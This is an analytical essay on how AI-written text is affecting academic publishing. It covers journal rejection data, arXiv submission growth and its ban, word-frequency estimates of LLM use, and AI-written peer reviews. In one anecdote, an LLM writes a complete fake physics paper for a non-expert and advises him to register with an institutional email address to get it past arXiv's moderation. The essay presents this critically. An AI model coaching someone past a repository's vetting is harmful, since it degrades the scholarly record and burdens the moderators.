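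The 3.2% will probably rise somewhat. Of the 144 papers in the highest band that went to reviewers, 46 are listed as neither rejected nor invited to resubmit, presumably because they arrived recently and were still under review. Among reviewed papers with a recorded decision, about 15% of those scoring above 0.30 were invited to resubmit, compared with 23% of those scoring below it. Heavy AI users therefore did worse at both stages, but most of the gap arose before any reviewer saw the paper.

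The editors also looked for rejected papers published elsewhere and found few. None of the rejected papers scoring above 0.70 had appeared in a top or otherwise selective journal, but 1.9% had appeared in some journal, compared with 0.8% of those scoring below 0.15. WashU's press release reports the opposite, that low-scoring papers were the most likely to be published. The 1.9% amounts to only about eight papers, too few to support a firm conclusion.

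### Authors outside English-speaking countries

People who write in a second language might gain the most from AI. To test this, the editors identified teams whose authors all worked at institutions outside countries such as the United States, Britain and Australia. They admit the measure is crude, because a university's country doesn't reveal an author's first language.

These teams used AI more, and editors rejected their papers far more often. They were 32 percentage points more likely than other teams to get a desk rejection, with AI score, readability, calendar quarter and handling editor held constant. An increase in AI score from 0 to 1 was associated with a rise of only 19 points. That rise was 27 points before the editors accounted for the authors' location, so nearly a third of the apparent AI effect came from where the authors worked.

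At the desk stage, AI use had about the same estimated effect for these teams as for others, with a difference of −0.6 points and a standard error of 4.4. This fits the editors' conclusion that AI "is not leveling the playing field." After review, however, AI use was associated with a rejection rate about 11 points higher for other teams, but close to no difference for these teams.

Thiel considers the 32 points a key finding that the editors should have explored further. She argues that authors trained elsewhere may arrange an argument in ways that reviewers mistake for bad writing, and that translating it into fluent English doesn't solve this. The editors list topic, theory and methods as other possible reasons, and their data can't separate these from prejudice against unfamiliar prose.

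The editors also say that newcomers to the field are among the heaviest AI users and gain nothing from it. The appendix barely supports this. A team with one standard deviation more past submissions to the journal had an AI score only 0.003 lower, a difference significant only at the 10% level.

### Papers by the same author

The most important limit on the study's claims about AI and rejection comes from comparing papers by the same first author. Among 2,447 submissions by first authors who submitted at least twice, an increase in AI score from 0 to 1 went with a 25 percentage point higher chance of desk rejection when the editors compared papers across authors. When they compared each author's papers only with one another, the difference fell to 5.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.8, and was no longer statistically significant.

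Thiel goes a little too far in concluding that the effect on rejection "disappears entirely" and depends on who uses AI. With a standard error of 5.8, the estimate is consistent with anything from a slight decrease in rejection to an increase of about 17 points, though not with the original 25. The estimate for rejection after review is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. The comparison also excludes anyone who submitted only once as first author, a group that may include some of the heaviest AI users.

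Still, the drop from 25 points to 5.5 suggests that much of the gap comes from differences between authors. People whose papers editors would reject anyway seem to use more AI. Authors may also use AI more on their weaker papers, hoping that polished prose will compensate, which would make AI look harmful even when comparing papers by the same author.

The opposite explanation is that AI makes papers worse. The editors suggest that authors may fall into "cognitive surrender", accepting a chatbot's text without the thinking that writing normally requires. The same-author result doesn't rule this out, but it makes it a weaker explanation for the rejections.

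Editors may also have reacted to the prose itself. The editors think it unlikely that they and their colleagues identified papers as AI-written at the time. But their first essay on the study, which Newport quotes, describes manuscripts with "a particular feel that is hard to pin down" and writing that "feels weightless". An editor could mark a paper down for that feel without suspecting AI use.

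The same-author result appears in a sentence of the main text and a footnote, but not in the abstract or the opening list of findings. The editors argue that the cause makes little difference to the journal, which is receiving too many AI submissions either way. That is reasonable as far as workload goes. The cause matters more to anyone designing rules, because limits on AI text would not make weak papers good, though they might slow down the people who write them.

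### AI-written reviews

Reviewers use AI as well. More than 30% of the journal's recent reviews show some AI writing, and the fastest-growing group has scores between 0.30 and 0.70. The editors could score only the 79% of reviews that reviewers had typed or pasted into the submission system.

The editors could study these reviews unusually well because they compared different reviews of the same manuscript and allowed for each reviewer's usual habits. A rise in AI score from 0 to 1 was associated with a drop of 2.4 standard deviations in Reading Ease and no significant change in length. Reviews with more AI writing also emphasized theory more and data less. In a simpler comparison, the share of counted terms that concerned theory was about six percentage points higher in reviews scoring above 0.70 than in those scoring below 0.30, and the share that concerned data was about six points lower.

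The editors measured this emphasis by counting words. Their theory list includes "framework", "mechanism" and "lens", so a chatbot that overuses such words would appear to focus on theory even if it made the same criticisms as a person. The result for data is harder to explain this way, and it is more worrying because checking the evidence is a large part of a reviewer's job.

AI-written reviews had no detectable effect on whether editors rejected a paper. The editors believe their colleagues ignore these reviews and rely on the human ones or on their own judgment. According to a follow-up essay in Organization Science, authors therefore receive fewer good reports and editors spend more time on each manuscript. Thiel instead sees the lack of a detectable effect as a mild argument for AI review under a journal's control, because even unsupervised AI reviews don't seem to distort decisions.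 The estimate doesn't support either interpretation much, because it is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

### The editors' workload

To cope with the volume of submissions, the journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to about 60. The average load per deputy editor stayed about the same, though some handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. The load on senior editors stayed level or fell. The number of senior editors grew faster than submissions did, so the journal probably recruited some of them for reasons other than AI.

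Most papers that editors rejected at the desk had low AI scores. After the launch, a third of desk rejections scored above 0.30 and only 15% above 0.70, although some of the others may contain AI text outside the abstract. The extra work had not obviously slowed the journal by the end of 2024. Pierce reported in February 2025 that papers that passed the desk stage got a decision in 72 days on average, and that the journal was continuing to improve "on every metric".

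## Submission counts: is computer science the worst affected?

Submissions to arXiv have grown much faster than submissions to *Organization Science*. Boboris reported on arXiv's blog that it received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total roughly doubled over the first eight years, then roughly doubled again in the next two. Staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026, about one for every four or five papers.

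There is also a figure for the year in between. Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, told Singh (2025) that arXiv received a record 26,000 submissions in September 2025. The yearly growth rate is (later count ÷ earlier count)^(1/years) − 1, which gives:

| Period | From | To | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 to September 2024 | 9,869 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2024 to September 2026 | 20,569 | 40,363 | 40% |
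| of which, to September 2025 | 20,569 | about 26,000 | 26% |
| of which, from September 2025 | about 26,000 | 40,363 | 55% |

The acceleration came well after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. arXiv averaged 15,136 submissions a month in 2021, and that number grew only about 10% a year through September 2024. Submissions to *Organization Science* also grew little in the first year after ChatGPT's launch. If AI caused the surge at arXiv, it was more likely the better models and research tools of 2025 and 2026 than the first chatbots.

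If submissions had kept growing at 10% a year after 2024, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026. It received nearly 16,000 more. As with *Organization Science*, and for the same reasons, this excess is not an estimate of the number of AI-written papers.

### What the totals count

Comparing the same month across years avoids distortion from seasonal swings in submissions. When arXiv set a record of over 12,000 papers in May 2018, it explained on its blog that submissions typically spike in spring and autumn, though the month varies (reprinted in Price 2018, *Preprints*).

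Times Higher Education wrote in its May report on the ban that arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions for the first time in March 2026, compared with 15,000 in 2020 and 5,000 in 2015. The 2020 figure is about right as a monthly average, but the 2015 figure is almost certainly too low. arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016 and averaged 10,293 a month in 2017. If 5,000 were correct, submissions would have nearly doubled in about a year and then taken another eight years to double again. Assuming 10% annual growth between 2015 and 2017, the 2015 average was roughly 8,500 a month. The March 2026 total was therefore about three and a half times the 2015 level, rather than the six times implied by the report. The report's figures also overstate growth before ChatGPT, because they show submissions tripling between 2015 and 2020 when the increase was about three quarters.

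arXiv's statistics page, *Monthly Submissions* (2026), counts new papers and not revised versions of old ones. The distinction matters for early 2026, when revisions seem to have jumped as well. Fowlie (2026) described a surge in revisions across all arXiv categories, based on an AI-generated analysis. The AI system speculated that authors were using generative AI to revise their papers, and Fowlie was sceptical.

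The published series also appears to leave out rejected papers. On 12 March 2026 the page listed 2,980,812 submissions. That total plus the 2,431 articles that arXiv had taken over from elsewhere exactly equals the number of articles available to readers, so every submission in the total must have been posted. Moderators therefore see more papers than the series shows. The September 2026 figure may include papers that were later rejected, because arXiv announced it on 1 October, before moderators could have dealt with every submission. If it does, 40% somewhat overstates the yearly growth since 2024.

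Even a perfect count of submissions couldn't separate the effect of AI from the growth of research. The total would rise by the same amount whether a thousand new doctoral students posted one paper each or ten people used a chatbot to write a hundred each. The number of papers per author would be a better measure. Boboris wrote that open-access repositories in general are seeing a sharp increase in submissions per author per month, and new researchers alone wouldn't cause that.

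More papers per author could mean more real results, since researchers use LLMs to work through large datasets, write code and design parts of experiments (Gault, 2026). But arXiv complained of more thin papers of narrow scope, more "salami papers" (several articles sliced from one study) and a marked increase in dense, AI-written ones. Salami papers predate AI, which makes them easier to produce. Thomas Dietterich, who by October was chairing arXiv's Editorial Advisory Council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors send a large number of low-quality papers. These submissions can delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

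### The size of computer science and its growth

Semafor's claim that computer science is the worst affected field could mean that it receives the most papers, that its submissions are growing fastest, or that it gets the most low-quality AI text.

Computer science is one of the largest fields on arXiv. In 2021 it accounted for 33.6% of submissions, compared with 19.6% for mathematics and 37.4% for all of physics. It had been growing faster than either since the early 2010s, so it has very probably overtaken physics by now. But its size is weak evidence of AI's effect, because the largest field would receive the most papers even without chatbots.

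Growth is more relevant, and in computer science it began long before ChatGPT. *Article statistics for 2013*, arXiv's page for computer science that year, lists 1,304 new papers in January. *Article statistics for 2020* lists 3,555 for January 2020, and *Article statistics for 2022* lists 4,635 for January 2022, the last January before ChatGPT's launch. The January count grew by about 15% a year over those nine years, with much of the growth coming from computer vision, machine learning and computational linguistics.

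*Authors and titles for December 2025*, which covers a month after the launch, lists 12,036 computer science entries. arXiv's listings normally include cross-lists, which here are papers whose main category is in another field but which were also filed under computer science. The January 2022 count was 5,503, including 868 cross-lists. On that basis, computer science grew by about 22% a year and had about a quarter more entries in December 2025 than the earlier trend would have produced. The comparison is rough because it uses different months of the year.

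Counts from around the same time are available for a few other fields. The figures for astrophysics come from a paper quoted on telescoper.blog. The figures for statistics are in arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* and *Article statistics for 2026*, and those for electrical engineering are in its *Article statistics for 2024* and *Article statistics for 2026*.

| Field | Earlier count | Later count | Growth per year |
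|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, with cross-lists | 5,503 in January 2022 | 12,036 in December 2025 | 22% |
| Statistics | 562 in January 2025 | 649 in January 2026 | 15% |
| Astrophysics | 16,333 in 2024 | 18,660 in 2025 | 14% |
| Electrical engineering | 838 in January 2024 | 901 in January 2026 | 4% |

Computer science ranks first, but growth also sped up in other fields. Astrophysics submissions grew by only about 4% a year from 2021, when there were 14,462, to 2024, and then by 14% in 2025. Statistics rose from 517 papers in February 2025 to 809 a year later, a much larger year-on-year rise than in January, although the earlier February count may be incomplete. All these figures end before most of the 55% rise in arXiv's total between September 2025 and September 2026, so the ranking could have changed.

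The best evidence for Semafor's claim concerns cs.AI, computer science's artificial intelligence category. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, relayed an arXiv comparison in which submissions to cs.AI grew more than sixfold from 2024 to 2026 while other categories roughly doubled. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's new limits on submissions, gives the same figure for cs.AI.

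Gault reported that the sixfold rise applied to computer science as a whole, which is impossible. Even if the field's share of submissions had stayed at its 2021 level of about a third, it would have received some 6,900 papers in September 2024. Six times that is over 41,000, more than arXiv received in all fields in September 2026.

cs.AI isn't the whole of AI research either. Machine learning, computer vision and computational linguistics have their own categories, and in 2021 these were among the largest in computer science. Most of arXiv's extra papers may well have gone elsewhere. Suppose, purely for illustration, that cs.AI received 5% of submissions in September 2024. A sixfold rise would then account for about a quarter of the additional papers, and the rest of arXiv would still have grown by about 75% in two years.

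### Other reasons for the growth of cs.AI

Growth in cs.AI is hard to interpret because AI is the category's subject as well as a tool for writing papers. Companies and governments have invested heavily in AI research, and researchers have moved into the field. A doctor who tests a chatbot on diagnoses, or an economist who studies AI's effect on wages, may now have reason to file a paper in cs.AI. The category would have grown quickly even if nobody had used an LLM to write a paper.

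Part of the sixfold rise in cs.AI may also reflect how authors label their work, since someone who once chose machine learning as the main category may now choose cs.AI for a similar paper. Papers can also be cross-listed under other fields. In January 2024, electrical engineering had 696 cross-lists alongside 838 papers of its own. 闻乐 doesn't specify in the article whether arXiv's comparison includes cross-lists. If it does, some of the rise could come from papers in other fields that added cs.AI as a second label.

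These explanations probably don't account for the whole rise. Training a researcher takes years, so the number of specialists can't have risen sixfold between 2024 and 2026. Established researchers can change subject or labels much faster, but a sixfold rise would require many of them to switch at once, or each to write far more papers. LLMs make writing quicker, and people who work on AI probably adopted them early, so AI tools plausibly contributed a good deal. The counts don't show how much, or how many of the extra papers are worthless.

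### Conference submissions

Computer scientists often publish mainly at conferences, which review papers and reject most of them. Conference submission counts are therefore a second measure of the surge, and they include papers that never reach arXiv.

Semafor's claim about computer science comes from a report Elizabeth Gibney wrote for Nature in February 2026, which Briefly excerpts in *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science*. According to Gibney, the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received more than 24,000 submissions, over twice as many as in 2025. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, received 21,575 in 2025, up 23% from 17,491 in 2024. The 2024 total appears to include a separate datasets and benchmarks track that the 2025 figure leaves out, so the real increase was probably larger.

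Submissions to ICML grew by far more than the 33% that Dahl reported for journals on ScholarOne in early 2026, and both rises happened within about a year. This supports the view that machine learning is growing unusually fast. It is weaker evidence about computer science as a whole, because both conferences focus on the part of the field that has attracted the most money and newcomers.

Conference totals also count some papers more than once. Researchers often resubmit a rejected paper to the next conference, so many rejections in one year can raise submissions the following year. Adding the ICML and NeurIPS figures together would therefore overstate the number of different papers. Resubmission could also make submissions grow faster than new work, although it seems unlikely to double a conference's submissions by itself.

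Gibney reports that computer science was growing before LLMs but describes the field as now "at breaking point", which is a judgment about whether reviewers can cope. A conference that receives twice as many papers needs roughly twice as many reviews, whether the extra papers came from chatbots or doctoral students.

### Rejections and low-quality papers

Rejections are better evidence of bad papers than submissions are. According to Briefly's summary of the Nature report, arXiv's monthly rejections rose fivefold to more than 2,400, while submissions rose by over 50%. Before the increase, arXiv was rejecting roughly 480 papers a month. If the mix of papers and the moderators' standards had stayed the same, 50% more submissions would have led to about 720 rejections. The other 1,700 or so must be due to worse papers or stricter moderation.

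arXiv did become stricter about computer science surveys and position papers in October 2025, but the rise in rejections started earlier. Ginsparg showed Singh a graph in which the rejection rate, historically low and stable, climbs from 2023 through September 2025. A rule announced at the end of October can't have caused that, although moderators may have been applying their existing standards more strictly.

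Ginsparg blamed mainly new submitters, not long-time contributors "going to the dark side". Some newcomers act in good faith after a chatbot has encouraged them too much, and he mentioned a man who spent three weeks convinced he had discovered a new branch of mathematics. Others pad their CVs with empty surveys or cite one another to raise their citation counts. Dietterich later complained about a few people who submit many papers, which is compatible with Ginsparg's account because a newcomer with a chatbot can also be prolific.

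The rejection total covers all of arXiv, so it doesn't show whether computer science was worst affected. Ginsparg gives an example from physics, where before LLMs a moderator could often spot an outsider's paper because the outsider declared Einstein wrong without engaging with earlier work. A breakdown of rejections by field would test Semafor's claim, but none of these reports includes one.

The evidence that computer science gets the most low-quality AI text is mostly testimony from arXiv. Its October 2025 restriction applied only to the computer science section, and 404 Media quoted arXiv as saying that many surveys there were "little more than annotated bibliographies". Moderators see the papers, so their account deserves weight, but surveys are only one type of paper. An earlier Semafor item, preserved in beSpacific's *Computer science papers rife with AI*, cited research suggesting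 that up to 22% of computer science papers might contain some AI text, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the research is bad.

Engineering may be worse affected than computer science, at least on its own server. engrXiv's *wrap of 2025* (2025) reported that the engineering archive declined roughly half of its submissions after an influx of plausible-sounding AI papers, which it compared to AI-generated pictures of people with six fingers on each hand. arXiv's 2,400 rejections a month are about 8% of what it receives, if it accepts about 26,000. The two servers have different authors and standards, and engrXiv's moderators say they became more aggressive, so the gap doesn't prove that engineering papers are worse, but it does make it risky to name a worst field from arXiv's figures alone. AI use is also spreading quickly in other subjects. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints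 acknowledged AI use* reports that the share was 4% in April 2026.

### The paper written in 54 seconds

The fake paper in Semafor's brief also comes from Gibney's report. Raphael Wimmer, who studies how people use computers at the University of Regensburg in Germany, tried Prism, an AI tool OpenAI released in January 2026. It took him 54 seconds to write up an experiment he had never performed. He wrote on Bluesky that "clogging the scientific publishing pipeline has never been easier."

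Ginsparg told Singh that he had seen something similar on a hiking trail in the Adirondacks. His son asked an LLM how to publicise a new theory of the universe. It wrote an abstract and a complete paper with figures and references, and explained how to submit the result to arXiv. When the son asked whether his lack of expertise would be a problem, it advised registering with an institutional email address. The exchange involved no actual theory and took under five minutes.

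Both demonstrations show that a convincing-looking paper now takes almost no effort to produce, while checking one has become more work. Moderators used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day, and fluent prose with the right references was a fair sign that the author knew the field. DSHR's Blog's *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) quotes Ginsparg's comment to Nature that AI slop (low-quality material mass-produced with AI) often can't be recognised from the abstract or even by skimming the full text. The blog compares the result to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a computer system with requests that take fewer resources to send than to answer.

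Neither demonstration shows how many fake papers exist. Wimmer made one to prove a point, and nothing in Gibney's account suggests he tried to publish it as real research. As fakes become easier to make, there will probably be more of them, but how many more depends on what people gain by submitting them and how often they get caught. Paper mills were selling authorship of fabricated papers long before chatbots.

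Nor would arXiv's one-year ban necessarily stop a paper like Wimmer's, which could have real references and no leftover remarks from the chatbot.

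## Studies that estimate AI text and compare authors

Several research teams have used vocabulary to estimate the amount of AI text in a whole field, which submission counts don't show. Unlike detectors such as Pangram, which classify one text at a time, their methods don't identify which papers contain AI text. Another team followed individual authors to see whether they posted more papers once their abstracts began to read like chatbot output.

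### Estimating AI text from word frequencies

Chatbots overuse certain words. Suppose one of these marker words appears in 1% of abstracts from before ChatGPT, in 10% of abstracts that an LLM wrote, and in 3% of current abstracts. The current abstracts are then a mixture of the two kinds. If *a* is the share that an LLM wrote:

3% = (1 − a) × 1% + a × 10%

a = (3 − 1) ÷ (10 − 1) = 0.22

About 22% of current abstracts are therefore AI-written, but the calculation doesn't identify which ones. Of 1,000 current abstracts, 30 contain the word, and people wrote about eight of those, so the word would be poor evidence against any particular author.

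The calculation assumes that people writing without AI still use the word as often as before. If their rate had risen to 1.5%, the AI share would be 18%. The calculation also assumes that the 10% rate is right for the chatbots and prompts that authors used. If the true rate were 6%, the AI share would be 40%. Authors who know the telltale words and delete them lower the estimate.

An estimate based on many words depends less on any one of them, and *Beyond Via* (2026), an analysis of word choice in academic papers, also notes that single words are a weak basis for an estimate. But even with many words, the estimate still depends on the sample of AI text used. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point out that two teams who generated their own samples got estimates of 35% and 18% for the same set of computer science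 abstracts from early 2024.

### AI text by field in 2024

The lower of those two figures came from a team at Stanford, which later extended its work to 1.1 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, compared the full vocabulary of human and AI text. To get realistic AI text, they had an LLM reduce human-written paragraphs to outlines and then write new paragraphs from the outlines. The content stayed roughly the same, so most of the difference was in the wording. They tested the method on mixtures of human and AI text in known proportions, made with papers from 2022, and its estimates were within 3.5 percentage points of the true share.

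| Papers | Abstracts, November 2022 | Abstracts, September 2024 | Introductions, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science (arXiv) | 2.4% | 22.5% | 19.6% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science (arXiv) | 2.9% | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| 15 journals of the Nature group | 3.4% | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| Mathematics (arXiv) | 2.5% | 7.7% | 4.1% |

Nearly all the abstracts in the first column predate ChatGPT, so that column is essentially the method's false-positive rate.

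These percentages are shares of sentences, not of papers. The earlier Semafor item that gave "up to 22%" for computer science papers with some AI text probably took its number from this study. The share of abstracts with at least one AI-modified sentence could be much higher, because an author can use a chatbot for only two sentences out of eight. Light corrections have little effect on the estimate, though. It rose by only about one point when the researchers had an LLM proofread a set of abstracts.

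The table is better evidence than submission counts that computer science is the worst-affected field, at least if "affected" means containing the most AI text. However, electrical engineering was close behind, and the figures are more than two years old.

Liang and colleagues also looked for signs of haste within computer science. By September 2024 the estimate was 22.9% for first authors who had posted three or more preprints as first author in 2023, and 20.0% for those who had posted fewer. It was 22.0% for papers of up to 5,000 words and 19.3% for longer ones. For papers closely resembling another paper it was 23.0%, compared with 18.7% for more distinctive ones. All three differences fit the idea that people used LLMs to produce thin papers quickly, but they are small, so careful authors must have been using LLMs nearly as much. Only two of 200 computer science papers from February 2024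 that the team checked by hand disclosed using an LLM in the writing.

### One in eight biomedical papers, or nine in ten

ScienceAlert's figure of about 1 in 8 biomedical papers comes from *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, a January 2026 preprint by Richard She, a biologist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The study used Pangram to check papers from 13 well-known journals, excluding their methods sections. Pangram flagged at least one passage as AI-generated in 12.4% of the papers published in 2025, but in none of 1,000 papers from 2021 and almost none from 2022 to 2024. The university publicised the result in *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) on 8 May 2026, six days before arXiv's announcement.

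Most of the flagged papers had only a few AI passages in otherwise human text. Only six of 5,077 papers appeared to be AI-written throughout, and none disclosed it. Richard She then examined 18 other 2025 papers by the six papers' senior authors, and Pangram classed only two as fully human. Heavy use seems to be concentrated in certain laboratories. It was also rare in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, so the 1 in 8 figure is an average over very different journals and doesn't describe biomedicine as a whole.

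In August 2026, Holzwarth and colleagues published a far higher estimate based on 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. They avoided the problem of the AI sample by assuming that every AI-assisted text contains the marker word, which gives the smallest AI share consistent with the data. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. At least (50 − 33) ÷ (100 − 33) = 25% of the abstracts must therefore have had help from an LLM.

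They then replaced the single word with a large group of marker words. Nearly every AI-assisted text contains at least one word from such a group, so the minimum estimate is close to the true share. By this method, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of LLM help in December 2025. The averages for all of 2025 were 53% and 77%.

The main potential source of error is change in human vocabulary. Suppose unaided authors would have used at least one of the words in 90% of papers, and 98.9% of papers now contain one. The formula then gives an estimate of 89%. If people had picked up some of the words from chatbots, so that the unaided share was really 95%, the estimate would be 78%. Other authors avoid the words on purpose, which makes the estimate too low. Holzwarth and colleagues think both effects are smaller than that of direct editing, and they cite a survey by the publisher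 Wiley in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 used LLMs to help with writing. Even if 89% is somewhat too high, "most papers" looks like a safe estimate.

The two biomedical estimates for 2025, 12.4% and 77%, differ mostly because they measure different things. Pangram flags passages that read as if an LLM wrote them, whereas word-frequency estimates also pick up human text that a chatbot edited. The estimates also cover different journals, and Pangram misses some text from the newest models. In a small test, it fully flagged only seven of ten abstracts written by ChatGPT 5.1, then newly released. It is quite possible that most biomedical authors now use an LLM somewhere in a paper but far fewer have it write whole passages.

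Neither figure measures carelessness. A paragraph that an author checked line by line can have the same words as one that nobody read, so these methods can't estimate how many papers would break arXiv's rule. Because 89% of papers in that literature showed some LLM help, a ban on all AI text would have affected nearly everyone publishing in it.

### Whether authors who use LLMs post more papers

The most direct evidence about output comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study in *Science* that Paul Ginsparg co-wrote. It used 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv, and SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities.

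They scored each abstract with a word-frequency model similar to Liang's, trained on abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. An author became an "adopter" in the first month after ChatGPT's release in which one of their abstracts scored above 0.1, meaning that an estimated more than 10% of it was AI text. The comparison group was authors with no such abstract by June 2024, each given a random adoption date. They compared how the two groups' monthly output changed after those dates, allowing for each author's usual output and for changes that affected everyone. They left the adoption month out of the overall estimate because an adopter must have posted a paper that month.

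| Server | Gain in output after adoption | Gain with a stricter threshold (0.5) | Extra papers per author per year | Average papers per author in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 20.1% | 0.83 | 2.38 |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 15.8% | 0.66 | 1.65 |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 42.5% | 0.55 | 1.83 |

The estimate of extra papers comes from a different statistical model, which the researchers consider less suitable for counts. On SSRN it implies a gain of about 30% over the 2022 average, half of the main estimate. The size of the effect depends a lot on how one measures it, but the effect was positive in every version and, on arXiv, in all 86 subject areas with at least 200 authors in the study.

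Identifying adopters this way is error-prone. Word frequencies work well for thousands of abstracts together but less well for a single abstract, which contains few words. The model's scores correlated at only 0.64 with those from GPTZero, a commercial detector. Every co-author of a flagged paper also counts as an adopter, including those who did not work on the text.

The study also leaves out many of the submissions that concern arXiv. It includes only authors with at least four papers between 2018 and 2021, so it doesn't cover the newcomers whom Ginsparg blamed for most of the bad submissions. The main estimate also excludes the core AI categories, to keep the boom in AI research from distorting it. Including them raises arXiv's estimated gain to about 48%.

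Researchers who adopted chatbots might have posted more papers anyway. A researcher with three finished projects has more reason to try a chatbot than one with nothing to write up, and would post more papers afterwards even if the chatbot saved no time. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this and make no causal claim.

### The dispute over adoption dates

In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, the economists Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed that dating LLM adoption by an author's first flagged paper can also produce an apparent gain where there is none, even if authors take up LLMs at random.

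If a detector flags each paper with probability *p*, the chance of at least one flag in a month with *n* papers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.15, that is 15% in a month with one paper and 39% in a month with three, so first flags tend to fall in busy months. The month just before adoption, which was the baseline for the month-by-month comparison, contains no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be a slow month. If output varies randomly around a fixed average, the baseline is expected to be only 1 − p, or 85%, of that average. Later months then appear about 18% higher (1 ÷ 0.85) even though average output hasn't changed.

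The economists then repeated the arXiv analysis with flags unrelated to AI. When they flagged abstracts containing "data", "paper" or "find", the average effect after "adoption" was 0.37 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.36 for their version of the LLM detector and 0.30 for random flags. The detector also produced an effect of 0.11 in a period that ended before ChatGPT existed. The published graph of rising output is therefore not, by itself, good evidence of a gain.

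In August 2026, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accept that the bias is real but argue that it is too small to explain their original result. The size of the bias depends on how often the detector flags papers, and the economists' random flags did not match the detector's rate. When the rates matched, the effect measured with the detector was larger than the effect measured with random flags by 0.119, or about 13%.

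The reply also includes tests that avoid the slow baseline month. Authors whom the detector flagged in 2023 posted 17% more papers in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, or 25% more with the stricter threshold. The same test on data from before ChatGPT showed no increase. The 2022–2024 comparison has no control group, so part of the increase could come from a general rise in output. A more cautious comparison, with future adopters in the control group, showed a gain of about 7%, which the team treats as a minimum.

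The reply makes a persuasive case that LLM users increased their output, but its estimates range from about 7% to 25%, well below the original 36% to 60%. It also cites the study by the editors of *Organization Science* as independent support. Their comparison of business schools points the same way, though the effect they found was also modest.

These findings don't explain the surge that preceded the ban, because the data end in June 2024, when arXiv's submissions were still growing at about 10% a year. The abstracts came from authors using the first generation of chatbots, and Kusumegi and colleagues expected newer models to have much larger effects.

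### Authors writing in a second language

Kusumegi and colleagues estimated authors' language backgrounds from their names and institutions. The gains were larger for people who probably write in a second language:

| Authors | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

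The article's text gives 43.0% for the first group on arXiv, but the supplement's caption gives that number for everyone with an East Asian name and 37.7% for those at Asian institutions. These estimates use the disputed adoption dates, so they probably overstate the absolute gains. Part of the gap between the groups could also be an artefact, because the bias grows with the share of papers that the detector flags. But other evidence shows that these authors use LLMs more. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that LLMs assisted 37% of biomedical papers in 2025 from countries where most people speak English natively, and 72% of those from other countries.

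These gains are compatible with the *Organization Science* editors' conclusion that AI was not levelling the playing field. A preprint server posts nearly everything it receives, so an author who writes faster has more papers online. *Organization Science* is selective, and fluent English didn't persuade its editors. LLMs may have made it much easier for these authors to submit papers, but not much easier to publish them in a leading journal.

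### Polished language as a sign of merit

The *Science* study also tested whether elaborate writing still indicates good research. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of abstracts by reversing the Flesch readability score, then checked which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex abstracts were slightly more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, followed the same pattern.

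The reversal is consistent but small. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, arXiv preprints with AI-assisted abstracts were about four or five percentage points less likely to be published if the abstract was 20 Flesch points harder to read. The gap shrinks to about one percentage point when the researchers hold the field and the month of posting constant. The month matters because a preprint from spring 2024 had little time to get published. At ICLR, AI-assisted papers that were 20 points harder to read scored about 0.06 lower on a scale from 1 to 10. These differences only weakly support the claim that complex AI prose "often disguises weak scientific contributions".

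The journal editors' main results are similar to those of the *Science* study. In both, AI text had longer words, and readability was a poor predictor of a paper's outcome. But only the editors compared papers by the same author, so the *Science* result could reflect heavier AI use by weaker researchers.

LLM use may also have widened what authors read, or at least what they cite. After adopting LLMs, authors cited about 12% more books, and the typical work they cited was about four and a half months newer. The researchers took the references from citation databases, which mostly list only real works, so this analysis would miss most hallucinated references.

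### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

In 2025 Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, received reviews of his ICLR 2026 submissions that were oddly wordy and asked for unusual statistical analyses. He offered a reward on X for scanning the conference's papers and reviews for AI text, and Pangram's chief executive accepted. According to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, Pangram screened 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews. It classed nearly 16,000 of the reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI in more than half.

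Pangram, an outside company, could analyze ICLR's papers and reviews because they are public, and it published the results for each one. False positives can't account for much of the flagged reviews. At the company's reported rate of one per 600 texts, Pangram would wrongly flag only about 130 of 75,800 human reviews. But "fully AI-generated" describes the wording, so a reviewer who read the paper, listed objections and asked a chatbot to write them up could end up in the same category as one who uploaded the PDF and pasted the answer.

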